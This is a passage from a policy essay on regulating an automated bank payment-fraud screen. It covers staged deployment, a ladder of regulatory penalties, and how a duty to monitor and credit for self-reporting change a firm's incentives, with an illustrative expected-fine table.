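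The screen could begin by scoring payments without holding any. In the next stage it would recommend holds for staff to confirm, then it would hold payments itself while staff reviewed every hold the same day. The bank would move to reviewing samples only after that stage. A major update would send the screen back a stage.

### A ladder of responses

If the only penalty is switching the system off, a regulator will hesitate to impose it, and the bank will know that. A series of increasingly severe penalties lets the regulator act earlier.

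| Response | When to use it | What changes at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower limits | A further sample confirms an alarm | The screen may release at most £2,000 to a new recipient without asking, instead of £10,000 |
| Freeze on changes | Errors rose after an update | The bank restores the last approved version and needs consent for the next update |
| Approval by staff | Too many holds are mistakes | Staff must confirm each hold within an hour |
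| Partial suspension | One kind of payment causes most of the errors | Fixed rules and staff handle those payments |
| Full suspension | The error rate stays above 2%, or the bank can't show what it is | The fallback handles every payment |

Partial suspension is probably underused. In the earlier breakdown of the screen's errors, the 10% of payments that went to new recipients accounted for 275 of the 500 daily mistakes. Suspending the screen for those payments would address over half of the errors, and the screen could keep checking the other 45,000 payments a day.

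Full suspension isn't always the safe choice. By the earlier break-even calculation, stopping a screen with a 2.1% error rate would do barely more good than harm. Before the regulator orders anyone to use the fallback, it should know from the stop drills how long the fallback can cope. It also has to check that the bank can carry out the other steps. For example, confirming every hold takes about 29 reviewers a day, so a bank with only five would end up confirming holds without properly checking them.

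The regulator needn't start with its weakest powers. The ICO's enforcement policy, which Reed and colleagues quote, reserves stronger powers for problems that become more frequent or severe, but lets the ICO use them immediately in serious cases when the public needs protection. If a bank hides its error rate, the regulator should immediately suspend at least part of the system.

If the ladder is published, a bank might decide to accept the lower steps and carry on as before. The regulator can discourage this by starting one step higher if the same problem returns within a year. Even after a month without problems, the screen should regain its full authority only once the bank has passed the approval test again, with no more than 27 errors on 2,000 payments.

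### When it pays not to know

All these arrangements rely partly on the firm's own monitoring, which the law can discourage. Reed and colleagues argue that firms will prefer ignorance when they would learn of a harm too late to prevent it but early enough to be held responsible for it. One finding can also expose a firm to action by several regulators. If a bank discovers bias while monitoring its system for the FCA, the same evidence might prove breaches of FCA rules, the GDPR and the EU AI Act.

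METR has acknowledged a similar danger in asking AI developers to disclose risks. A summary of its proposals, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, notes that developers might avoid discovering risks.

The argument is plausible, but Reed and colleagues infer it from the structure of the law and don't measure how many firms monitor less as a result. The suspicious shutdowns of American air pollution monitors suggest that the incentive can be real. The incentive is weaker when ignorance costs the firm money. If the bank has to refund fraud victims, it has a strong reason to find out how much fraud its screen misses. It has less reason to count wrongful holds, because they cost it little.

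A *duty to monitor* and *credit for self-reporting* can change the bank's calculation, and they work better together. Suppose the screen has exceeded its limit, the fine for this is £2 million, and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out by itself. The bank's expected fines under the current rules would differ from those under a stricter scheme in which a bank that fails to monitor always pays £1 million, self-reporting halves the £2 million fine, and examiners who read the monitoring logs find hidden results 80% of the time.

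| What the bank does | No duty and no credit | Duty, credit and examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't monitor | £0.2 million | £1.2 million |
| Monitors and reports the problem | £2 million | £1 million |
| Monitors and hides the problem | £0.2 million | £1.6 million |

Without the new rules, reporting a problem costs the bank ten times as much as not looking for one. Credit for reporting would, on its own, have to cut the fine by more than 90% to change that, and a duty to monitor would, on its own, encourage the bank to look for problems but not report them. With all three measures, reporting becomes the cheapest choice. The amounts are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of monitoring and the benefit of fixing a problem early.

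Employees can also make it riskier for companies to hide things from the regulator. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to give certain staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent whistleblower protection, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

The duty has to specify what counts as monitoring. Otherwise the bank could meet it by checking only 400 payments a day to its customers' landlords and energy suppliers, where mistakes are rare. The minimum is a random sample that includes payments nobody complained about.

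The regulator should also specify how much credit a firm gets for reporting itself. The ICO says organisations that do so can expect it to take that "into account", but a firm deciding whether to report would want to know how much credit it would get. The regulator could offer the full reduction for a notice within 72 hours of discovery and nothing after two weeks. OpenAI, which waited at least 29 days to tell Australia, would have received no credit under that rule.

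A discount from the FCA wouldn't stop the ICO from imposing its own fine for the same problem. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where both already work with Ofcom and the competition authority, would be a sensible place to agree on a common approach.

METR proposes sharing sensitive findings only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A firm would then risk less by knowing about a problem, because its competitors wouldn't see the finding. But customers can't claim compensation for a mistake they never hear about, so any credit should reduce only the fine. If the bank discovers that it wrongly held 10,000 payments, it should still tell the affected customers and compensate them for the harm.
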